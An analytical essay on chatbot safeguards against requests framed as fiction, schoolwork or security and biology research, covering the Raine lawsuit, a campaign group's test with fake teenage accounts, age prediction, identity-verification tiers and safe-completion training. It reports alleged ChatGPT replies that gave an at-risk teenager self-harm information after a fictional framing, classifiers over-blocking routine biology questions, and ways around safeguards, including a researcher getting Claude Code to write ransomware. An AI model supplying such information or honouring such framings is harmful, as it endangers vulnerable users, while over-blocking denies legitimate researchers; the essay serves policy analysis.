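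They allege that ChatGPT introduced the idea of a fictional purpose. In an exchange they quote from March 2025, it offered to help if Adam was asking as a writer and added that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. Adam later gave a fictional purpose himself, and ChatGPT allegedly then supplied information it had at first withheld.

The lawyers argue that ChatGPT had taught Adam how to get around its safeguards, and that it understood he was probably asking for himself. The message they quote doesn't quite support the second point, since it mentions both fiction and personal reasons without indicating which is more likely. But by the lawyers' account, Adam had already told ChatGPT that he often fantasised about killing himself, which was much better evidence. After that, a claim to be writing fiction should have counted for very little.

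In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said that Adam had reported having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that OpenAI's lawyers accused Adam of repeatedly disguising his intentions to bypass the warnings. News summaries disagree about whether OpenAI's filing mentions the fictional purpose or whether only his parents do.

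According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which prohibit bypassing safety measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to act.

The two sides more or less agree that Adam sometimes gave a false purpose, but they disagree about who was responsible for it. It matters who mentioned the purpose first, because a stated purpose is weaker evidence once the chatbot has suggested it. Suppose 1,000 people ask a worrying question, of whom 900 are writing fiction and 100 are at risk. If the chatbot suggests nothing, perhaps 80% of the writers mention a story and 10% of the people at risk invent one, so about 1.4% of those who mention a story are at risk. If the chatbot first says that it can help writers, 95% of the writers and 60% of the people at risk might mention a story, and about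 6.6% of those who mention one would be at risk.

A chatbot can reasonably ask why a user wants information, as a librarian might, and one that never asks will turn away more novelists. An open question would do less harm than one that includes an acceptable answer. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and forbade it to ask users to clarify what they meant. If so, the March message doesn't fit those rules well, because it invited Adam to explain himself.

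The fictional purpose can't explain most of what the family alleges. In the other conversations their lawyers quote, including the last, Adam describes his own attempts and plans. The lawyers chose those conversations, and OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025, OpenAI added that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed.

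### Scores for single messages

OpenAI also had moderation software that scored Adam's messages separately from ChatGPT's replies. His parents' lawyers allege that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. If so, even a 90% threshold would have given OpenAI 23 occasions to step in. The software allegedly scored the last photograph Adam uploaded at 0%, though the image related directly to his plan.

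A score of zero is less surprising if the software judged each item alone, because the evidence that Adam was in danger was spread over months of conversation. A system that looks only at the latest message will give too much weight to a one-sentence claim about a character.

ChatGPT itself had access to the history, but its training may have been less effective in long conversations. The amended complaint cites OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to all requests for self-harm instructions made in a single message, but to only 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole drop. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

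The litigation has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that the court had grouped several similar cases into a single California proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which had helped bring the original Raine complaint, announced three suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The accounts of Adam's conversations are still allegations, and a court could decide the case on product liability without deciding how a chatbot should respond when a user says a request is for fiction.

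### A test with accounts posing as 13-year-olds

Three weeks before the Raine family sued, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Fake friend* (2025), a test of how ChatGPT treated younger teenagers. The Center is a campaign group as well as a research organisation. Researchers opened accounts as three invented 13-year-olds and recorded conversations of up to two hours about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. They had written 20 prompts in advance for each teenager, according to Vilcarino's *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (2025).

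The group then repeated its questions on a larger scale and classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically warned against the activity but still gave detailed, personalised plans.

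ChatGPT did refuse some requests. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union programme, describes these refusals as easy to get around by giving another purpose, such as schoolwork. The chatbot can't check this claim, just as it can't check whether a user is writing fiction. The claim would often be true, since schools set work on eating disorders and drugs.

The campaign group wrote the prompts and decided what counted as harmful, and the result depends heavily on both. It doesn't show how often real 13-year-olds get dangerous answers. The sample is also effectively smaller than 1,200 responses. Three sets of 20 prompts make 60, so each prompt would have about 20 responses, and the repeats probably add little information. For a result near 50%, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points with 60 independent answers, compared with 3 with 1,200.

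Even so, a detailed plan for self-injury is a bad answer to give a 13-year-old under almost any criteria, and the test showed that such answers from ChatGPT were not rare accidents. The test is weaker evidence about the effect of a stated purpose. The researchers could have measured that effect by sending the same requests with and without a stated purpose.

Better Internet for Kids reports that when the group later put the questions to GPT-5, the next model, 53% of responses were harmful, up from 43% before. The 43% can't be the August figure, which was "more than half", so the two tests must have differed in some way, and the results don't show a clear trend.

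### Different rules for teenagers and adults

OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, which the amended complaint reproduces, told ChatGPT to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The rule made no exception for fiction, so it covered novels that depict suicide, such as *Anna Karenina*. It also doesn't mention instructions, the most dangerous kind of content, although most instructions would presumably count as encouragement.

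The lawyers allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, they say, the company removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. They present the old rule as a clear boundary that OpenAI gave up to keep people talking. The rule was clear, but under it the chatbot would have refused novelists, and a flat refusal can be a poor response to someone who is confiding in it. These are good reasons to let a chatbot discuss suicide, but they don't justify answering questions about methods.

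In September 2025 Altman announced a different approach. By default, ChatGPT should not give anyone instructions for suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts one. For users under 18, it would not discuss suicide or self-harm even in creative writing. In December OpenAI added principles for teenagers to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and extended the stricter treatment of teenagers' requests to those presented as hypothetical, historical or educational.

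Whether ChatGPT was supposed to write a story now depended on who asked for it rather than on the text itself. Two people could send the same request, and ChatGPT was supposed to accept one and refuse the other.

This only works if OpenAI knows who is a teenager. In January 2026 it began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer accounts. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, when its owner is active and what age they have given. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the teenage version. Adults wrongly given this version can prove their age, for example with a selfie.

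Age prediction is another classifier with its own threshold. Suppose 2,000 people, 300 of them teenagers, ask ChatGPT for a story about suicide. If the software recognises 90% of the teenagers and mistakes 5% of the adults for teenagers, ChatGPT will refuse 270 teenagers and 85 adults, and write the story for 30 teenagers. Nearly a quarter of the people it refuses will be adults. Most of these adults can correct the mistake with a selfie, but some will be reluctant to provide one in order to write about suicide.

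People will adapt to this classifier too. For example, a teenager can borrow a parent's account. But the classifier relies on a pattern of use over several months, which is harder to change than a word or a stated purpose.

A bigger weakness is that age is a proxy for vulnerability. A suicidal man of 35 gets the permissive rules, while a 17-year-old writing a short story about a dead friend gets the strict ones. OpenAI has other tools for adults, and said in February that they would soon be able to name a trusted contact whom it could notify if they seemed to need support. The defence of the age rule is that the chatbot doesn't have to judge whether anyone is telling the truth about writing a story, since the answer makes no difference for teenagers.

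### What happens to an act inside a story

Altman's rule for adults distinguishes depicting a suicide from explaining how to carry one out. The philosopher John Searle's account of fiction helps explain why this distinction makes sense.

In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), Searle argued that someone who asserts a statement is committed to its truth, should have evidence for it and should believe it. A reporter who writes that a minister has resigned is at fault if the minister has not. A novelist can write the same sentence without being at fault because she is only pretending to assert it, with no intent to deceive. Writers and readers share conventions that suspend the usual commitments of assertion.

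Searle also argued that the writer's intention makes a text fiction, not anything in the text itself, so a reporter and a novelist can write the same sentence. Software can look for clues such as dialogue, but someone lying about writing fiction can include dialogue too. With a chatbot, it isn't obvious whose intention counts, because the user asks for the story, the model writes it, and the user can later use the text for a purpose unrelated to fiction.

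Pretending usually involves doing something real. In Searle's example, a child who pretends to drive a parked car really moves the steering wheel. Likewise, a novelist who pretends to assert something writes real sentences, and any effect that depends only on those sentences is the same as if the assertion were sincere.

When a gangster in a novel tells a shopkeeper that his shop will burn, no one has threatened a real shopkeeper, because a threat needs a real speaker who presents himself as willing to act on it. Similarly, an author can give a Nazi character a speech in praise of Hitler without endorsing Hitler.

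Instructions are different because they can work outside the story. Laura Esquivel's novel *Like Water for Chocolate* contains recipes that a reader can cook from, even though the cook in the story never existed. Searle himself allowed that parts of a novel can be accurate or inaccurate about the real world. He wrote that if Sherlock Holmes took an impossible route from Baker Street to Paddington, Conan Doyle would have made a mistake. A dangerous procedure in a story can be right or wrong in the same way, and a reader can follow it if it is right.

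Fiction can make instructions less reliable, because nobody vouches for them and, as sensible readers know, a thriller writer may change a step on purpose. This matters little if the chatbot has tried to make the scene accurate, and a reader can often check the details elsewhere.

### Harms that a fictional frame can and cannot remove

Harms can therefore be divided into frame-dependent ones, which putting the words in a story can remove, and frame-independent ones, which it can't. Threats, harassment and praise of violence are mostly frame-dependent. Usable instructions are frame-independent, and so is a real person's home address, which exposes that person just as much when it appears in a story.

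The category "self-harm" covers both encouragement and methods. A story can change whether someone is urging another person to self-harm, but a method is just as usable when it appears in fiction. A fictional purpose should therefore lower the concern about encouragement but not the concern about methods, and a single self-harm score can't reflect this difference.

Some text is harmless in a story but harmful when someone uses it outside the story. The scam phone call from the start of this account is an example, because a swindler could read the same lines to a real pensioner. The suicide letters that ChatGPT wrote in the campaign group's test carry the same risk, because a user can sign a character's letter as their own. How cautious a chatbot should be depends on how much its text adds to what the user could write alone. Most people can write their own farewell letter, but a swindler may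 gain a lot from a fluent scam script in a language he doesn't speak.

Depiction itself may also do harm. After Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenager's suicide, in March 2017, Bridge and colleagues estimated that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 17 was 28.9% higher than expected in the following month. Daniel Romer reanalysed the data, allowing for existing trends, and found much weaker evidence that the series had an effect. If the effect is real, it occurred even though viewers knew they were watching fiction. This is probably the best argument for OpenAI's rule for teenagers. But the same argument applies to films and novels, and few people would accept a ban on lending *The Bell Jar* to a 17-year-old.

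### The case for dark fiction

Given the evidence of what dark fiction does for people, it seems wrong to me to treat it as a luxury that can be given up for safety. A chatbot company should have to answer the strongest case for it.

People who have lived with suicidal thoughts often recognise themselves in a novel before they can describe those thoughts to anyone. Readers have recognised themselves this way in Sylvia Plath's *The Bell Jar* for sixty years. Other readers learn from fiction what a friend or a child may be going through. To help either group, a writer has to include suicidal thoughts in the story and may have to describe them in impolite language.

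Accuracy can also make a story safer. Flaubert made Emma Bovary's death slow and ugly, which counters romantic ideas about suicide far better than a heroine who falls gracefully asleep. A chatbot that will write only vague, tasteful deaths may produce more dangerous scenes. Authorities have often failed to tell great books from corrupting ones. French prosecutors tried Flaubert in 1857 for offending public morals, and the court acquitted him.

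A chatbot's rule also affects more writers than a publisher's does. An author rejected by one publisher can try another, but OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. If many of them draft their fiction with it, one company's caution could affect what a whole generation writes about. Refusals can also harm teenagers by suggesting that nobody should mention suicide.

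All of this supports letting a chatbot write about despair, cruelty and death in as much depth as a writer wants, but it gives much less support for including a working method. Emma's death is convincing because of what happens to her body and to the people around her, and a reader could not tell whether the dose was right.

### A novelist, a person in crisis and someone who could be either

A rule that allows the story but withholds usable instructions limits a novelist only slightly. The chatbot can still help her write the quarrel beforehand, the discovery and the funeral. She will occasionally be refused a technical detail she wanted, but she can leave it vague or look it up. The rule suits professionals such as security researchers less well, because they may need the dangerous detail itself.

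Under this rule, pretending to write a novel doesn't help a person in crisis get information about methods. The chatbot doesn't have to detect the lie, because it would withhold the same information from a real novelist. If Adam Raine's parents are right about the March exchange, the rule would have prevented ChatGPT from giving him the information it did, regardless of who first mentioned fiction.

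A person in crisis who claims to be writing fiction may also be telling the truth. Plath was a novelist and was at risk, and plenty of people write about suicide because they are thinking about it. Establishing that the story is real therefore does not show that the writer is safe. If someone has described their own attempts earlier in the conversation, the chatbot should respond to that even when the manuscript is real.

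The hardest case is a user the chatbot knows nothing about. Suppose an adult with a new account asks for a story narrated by a man on the last day of his life. The chatbot can write it without describing a suicide method, and can ask about the narrator, which a novelist will probably enjoy answering. But an honest story in that voice may present death as a relief, and that could hurt a reader who is close to suicide. The division between kinds of harm doesn't help here, because the danger depends on the user's state of mind, which the chatbot doesn't know.

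A user's follow-up questions may help show whether a request is really for fiction. A scene has to convince its readers, but the method it describes doesn't have to work in real life. Someone who keeps asking whether it would work wants information the story doesn't need. A few novelists will ask anyway because they take pride in their research, and the chatbot will refuse to tell them.

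## Chatbot requests presented as security or biology research

Unlike most novelists, security researchers often need a method that works. They may have to show that an attack succeeds before a system's owner will fix the flaw. A researcher might ask a chatbot to find a weakness in a login page and write code that gets past it, and a thief could send exactly the same words. Both would be describing the task truthfully, so the request would contain no false claim for the chatbot to detect.

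Requests like this are dual-use, meaning the answer serves both protective and harmful purposes. Escape, a security company, gives the example of asking a model to find a broken permission check and prove that someone could exploit it. This describes both an attack and the test a defender runs to close the gap first. Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developed captopril, a high blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

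The researcher could add that the system's owner has authorised her test, but the thief can make the same claim.

### What an identity check adds

Suppose 1,000 people send the same request, and 999 of them are defenders. If the chatbot refuses, it blocks 999 people to stop one.

Now suppose the company checks who people are before it answers, and the check admits 90% of defenders and 5% of attackers. On average it admits 899 defenders and 0.05 attackers. Over twenty groups of this size, that makes one attacker among nearly 18,000 defenders. The text has not changed, but the evidence has. In odds, the calculation is:

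999 × (0.90 / 0.05) = 17,982

Passing the check multiplies the odds that someone is a defender by 18, whatever the odds were before. The check is much less useful when most of the people asking are malicious. If 900 of 1,000 people who ask for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) are attackers, the same check admits 90 defenders and 45 attackers, so a third of those admitted are attackers.

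Anthropic's early rules for its Claude models, described in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, separated activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use", such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Claude blocked both by default, but verified professionals could get the block lifted only for dual-use activities.

Whether to answer depends on the possible harm as well as the odds, because one attacker may do more harm than thousands of defenders do good. Refusing makes sense only if the attacker's harm would outweigh the benefit to 999 defenders without the check, or to about 18,000 with it. An attack on an online shop would do far less harm than that, but an engineered epidemic might do enough. A company can therefore reasonably be stricter about biology than about software, even if hardly any biologists mean harm.

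The 5% is the weakest number in the example. Attackers can try again, and ten independent attempts at 5% each would give an attacker a 40% chance of getting in, which would cut the ratio to about 2,200 defenders per attacker. A government weapons programme with a registered front company might pass the check as often as an honest laboratory, in which case the check would add no evidence and the odds would stay at 999 to 1. Anthropic says sophisticated actors of this kind know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

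### From a closed list to a public model

In April 2026 Anthropic used a list of names, about the simplest identity check possible, to control access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had no plans to release the model generally. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later added about 150 more.

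A list like this excludes almost every defender. The best argument for it is that the listed organisations maintain software nearly everyone uses, so when they fix a flaw in Linux, they also protect people who never had access to Mythos.

On 9 June Anthropic launched the same underlying model in two forms. Approved organisations got Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and the public got Claude Fable 5. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model called Claude Opus answers instead, and the user is told. The classifiers also screen for distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's answers.

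Mistaken flags do less harm when requests are rerouted. A student who asks how prions fold still gets an answer, probably a good one. The company can therefore set a lower threshold for flagging than it could if it refused every flagged request. It deliberately did this for biology, launching Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

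Three days after the launch, the White House directed that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, should use either model. Anthropic suspended both for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), and later restored them. Nationality is a poor proxy for what someone will do with a model, though it is easy to write into a rule. A ban on foreign nationals blocks a Canadian defending a hospital network in Toronto but still lets an American criminal in Ohio use the model.

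Anthropic then narrowed the safeguards. In August it rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from and retrained the classifier on them, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests. In September, Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the next version could look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Users of its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards.

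By November, though, Anthropic had decided that its classifiers weren't good enough for its next models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers to the standard more capable models require. That suggests he was worried about misuse the classifiers would miss, which does more harm when the model is more capable.

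### What Anthropic counts as a mistake

Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. This is an average, so some groups could be interrupted much more often. If biologists accounted for 3% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted every one of those sessions, along with 1% of all others, the average would still be about 4%.

Anthropic counts a false positive when a classifier flags content outside the scope of its rules, which cover virology, toxicology and molecular design. If the system reroutes an honest cancer researcher's question about designing a molecule, the classifier has therefore worked correctly. The false-positive rate measures how well the classifier follows a rule about subjects, although Anthropic is worried about people building weapons. Anthropic has been open about using subject matter as a proxy for that conduct.

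A company can also reduce false positives by changing which requests it allows. Suppose requests to find vulnerabilities had caused 50 of every 100 cybersecurity interruptions. Allowing those requests would remove 50 interruptions, so improvements to the detector would need to remove only ten more to reach the 60% reduction. Anthropic acknowledges that the new permission accounts for part of the drop but doesn't specify how much.

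It also describes the results in different ways. In August the 85% referred to all biology-related rerouting, but in September it referred to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The 60% appears both as a drop in false positives and as a drop in all interruptions. If both descriptions are accurate, either nearly all the interruptions had been mistakes, or the correct ones fell by about 60% too. None of these figures gives the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block, which a researcher choosing a tool would want to know.

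### How blocked researchers responded

Graham Helton, who works on red teams (groups that attack an organisation's systems to test them), triggered the new safeguards in April. He had asked Claude Code to point out interesting patterns in the settings for git hooks, small scripts that the programming tool Git runs automatically. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduces the error message, which gave him the options of editing his last message, starting a new session, switching to an older model or applying for verification.

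Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users who want to return to Fable that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. The advice is reasonable, although it seems to defeat the purpose of the block because an attacker would do the same. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Removing an irrelevant file corrects that mistake without concealing anything.

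Anthropic also charges for some requests that its biology and distillation classifiers block before the model produces any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, explaining that its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories where it does charge. By that account, security researchers are more likely than biologists to be blocked by mistake, although blocking an honest virologist's question doesn't count as a mistake.

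Helton applied for verification, and a few days later Anthropic approved him for dual-use work but warned that ransomware would stay blocked. He then got Claude Code to write ransomware. He concluded that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust" and that the ransomware ban was more of a suggestion. This was a single test of a model that Anthropic has since replaced, but the safeguards failed on an activity that the company had singled out as almost always malicious.

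A writer at the security site AppSec Santa (2026) was more sympathetic after going through the same process. An explanation of how attackers steal login tokens looks the same to a classifier whether the person asking wants to detect the theft or commit it. The writer therefore saw the block as a reason to add an identity check and did not complain that the classifier had misread the request.

A verified researcher gives the chatbot company a name, a job and a history that it can check. These are much harder for an attacker to fake than a sentence saying the testing is authorised.

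The evidence from biologists is thinner and mostly second-hand. Silicon Canals reported that in Fable's first days, its classifiers rerouted routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and cancer. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash, but said it came from AI researchers. The August update was meant to fix the handling of such basic questions. It did much less for professionals, since Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed the same month that researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus models.

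*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker model. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep a copy.

### Who can get verified

Anthropic's verification scheme for security work began with one level of access and expanded to three in October 2026. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

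| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of permitted work | Analysing malware, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
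| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access also need evidence that outsiders can check, such as an accreditation or public credit for discovering a vulnerability. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access. The answer to the same text now depends on who sends it, as it does under ChatGPT's rules for teenagers.

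Some activities remain prohibited in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data. Requests with "stated malicious intent" are also prohibited, but this rule can't catch attackers who don't state their intent. Approved users may still be blocked when doing permitted work. In September, Anthropic emailed one approved user instructions for reporting a suspected mistake so that staff could review the block.

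OpenAI started a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that it began with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers for people who could show they were defenders. GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for verified users, refuses legitimate security work less often and can examine compiled software without its source code, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. The scheme is now called Daybreak Access and has tiers named Blue and Red, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.

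The equivalent for biology, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, came later. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. They can use Mythos with safeguards adjusted for professional research, but its other restrictions still apply. By November, when Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* introduced the newest version, life scientists could apply for access, but verification remained the only way to use the model.

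### Stolen accounts, insiders and privacy

An identity check doesn't stop a thief who logs in to an approved user's account. In the invented example, the company admits about 18,000 defenders for every attacker. If thieves took over one account in 3,000, there would be about six stolen accounts for every attacker who passed the check, so account security would matter more than vetting.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened access. OpenAI required individual members to use a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, from 1 September, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace the keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys. Red teams must also work on devices that their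 organisation controls.

Insiders are harder to stop because their identities are genuine. Anthropic requires background checks for the two higher tiers and limits the number of users. A verified firm's staff can use Claude to test a client's systems once Anthropic has approved that service, but the client can't prompt the model or see its raw output. Without this rule, one firm could give access to hundreds of people nobody had checked. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company's measures won't prevent all misuse and presents them as an addition to its other safeguards.

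Monitoring is the main defence against a dishonest insider, because a series of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request does. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days by default. Researchers have good reasons to object, as their prompts may describe unpatched flaws in a client's network or an unpublished drug. At first, companies with the strictest privacy agreements could not join, because the April application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations for which Anthropic stored no data.

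Anthropic replies that it doesn't train models on the retained data, logs every time staff look at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. It has also designed a system in which the data stays on cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated checks still run, but by default the customer does any human review. This works well for a bank that worries about Anthropic's staff reading its prompts, but is a weaker solution if the customer's own employee is the problem or the customer is a front company. It doesn't help an independent researcher with a personal subscription, who has to accept the 30-day retention.

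### People the programmes leave out

The check in the invented example turns away about 100 of the 999 defenders, and those 100 are probably not a random sample. Suppose 100 of the defenders are students or work alone. A check that admits 98% of the other 899 and only 18% of these 100 still admits 90% overall. The 90% figure would not show that the check excludes most students and people who work alone.

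A security researcher described being turned away in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. The researcher worked for a large company and had passed Anthropic's verification immediately, but wanted to join OpenAI's scheme to do personal research. The application failed even though the identity check succeeded, and support staff said they had no way to escalate it. The researcher suspected a bug. The failure was unrelated to anything the researcher had asked a model to do.

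The published criteria favour established organisations too. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community as a factor. An honest student could fail on that ground without raising suspicion. At Anthropic, individuals can analyse malware under Defense Access but can't get the tier that permits writing exploits. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration, which rules out most people who are just starting. They can still learn on weaker models, but they will compete with professionals who have the stronger ones.

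Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes the broader objection that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. This was a fair description in April, when Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. It is less true now that people can apply under published criteria, but Anthropic still judges the applications and can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

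Anthropic replies in part that most people don't need verification. Anyone can use its general models to review code or fix known flaws, and Fable can now search for new ones. The company has also looked for ways to share what Mythos can do without sharing the model. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* described building it into security tools that defenders already use. Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. That could help a hospital with no security researchers more than a verified account would, but it offers much less to a student who wants to learn how attacks work.

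## Judging the answer rather than the request

An identity check gives a company better evidence about a user, but most chatbot users will never apply for one, and they can easily change the purpose they state. A company can therefore rely less on the stated purpose and judge whether the answer itself would be dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this.

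### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI's earlier models learned which requests to answer in full and which to refuse. The paper's example is a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's shorter account, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, notes that the person asking could be preparing a Fourth of July display or building explosives. o3, a model trained the old way, received two versions of the question that asked for the same figures. It answered one in full and refused the other because its wording sounded more sinister.

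Under the new method, called safe completion, the model should help as much as it can without including anything the policy prohibits. In the first stage of training, engineers attach the relevant written policy to a request and have a reasoning model work out an answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. The engineers then remove the policy from the request and train the new model to reproduce the reasoning and answer, so it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The training examples include full answers, general answers that leave out operational detail, and refusals that give a reason and suggest alternatives.

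The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One grader scores safety (s) from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores helpfulness (h) from 0 to 1, and a good alternative can score well even if the model withholds what the user asked for. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

Suppose full instructions for the fireworks score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.05 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.05. General advice about safety standards and where a professional can find the figures might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours the advice. If OpenAI had averaged the two scores instead of multiplying them, the full instructions would have earned 0.5.

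Multiplying the scores still allows some bad trades between helpfulness and safety. A very helpful answer with a small violation, scoring 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, would get a higher combined score than the safe advice. How often this happens depends on how much the safety grader deducts for small violations.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy was based on whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing, while the new one is based on whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For example, ChatGPT is allowed to describe in broad terms how car thieves usually work, but not to give targeted instructions. This test suits content such as working instructions, which is harmful however the request is framed.

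A stated purpose can still count against a user. Someone who says they want to blow up a building should get a refusal even if they ask only for general information. A malicious user who hides their intent should get no more than the general answer anyone would get.

In practice, an innocent purpose may still get a user more than that, because the model and both graders receive the whole request. Yuan and colleagues show o3's answers to both versions of the fireworks question but GPT-5's answer to only one. They didn't measure how often changing only the stated purpose changes GPT-5's answer, which would be the most direct test of the method.

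### Comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in architecture, training data and general ability as well as safety training.

The models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, four times each. A reasoning model judged the user's intent from the prompt alone and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. It also scored answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4, but the paper reports these scores only for safe answers. The table compares the safe-completion models with the refusal-trained ones.

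| Apparent intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher |

The controlled pair is the better evidence about the training method. Its safety gain came on dual-use requests, where the method should help most. The gain of 10 percentage points on malicious requests didn't appear in the controlled pair, so it may come largely from other differences between o3 and GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues suggest that stronger models also learn the method better.

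The large rise in helpfulness on malicious requests is less impressive than it looks, because a model can gain a point or two by refusing more constructively, without giving the user any more of what they asked for. A bare refusal scores 1 on this scale, safety advice scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3. The advice or alternative can still help a person in trouble.

The unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so its rate of serious failures was at least two-thirds lower. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was about the same and helpfulness rose by roughly half a point.

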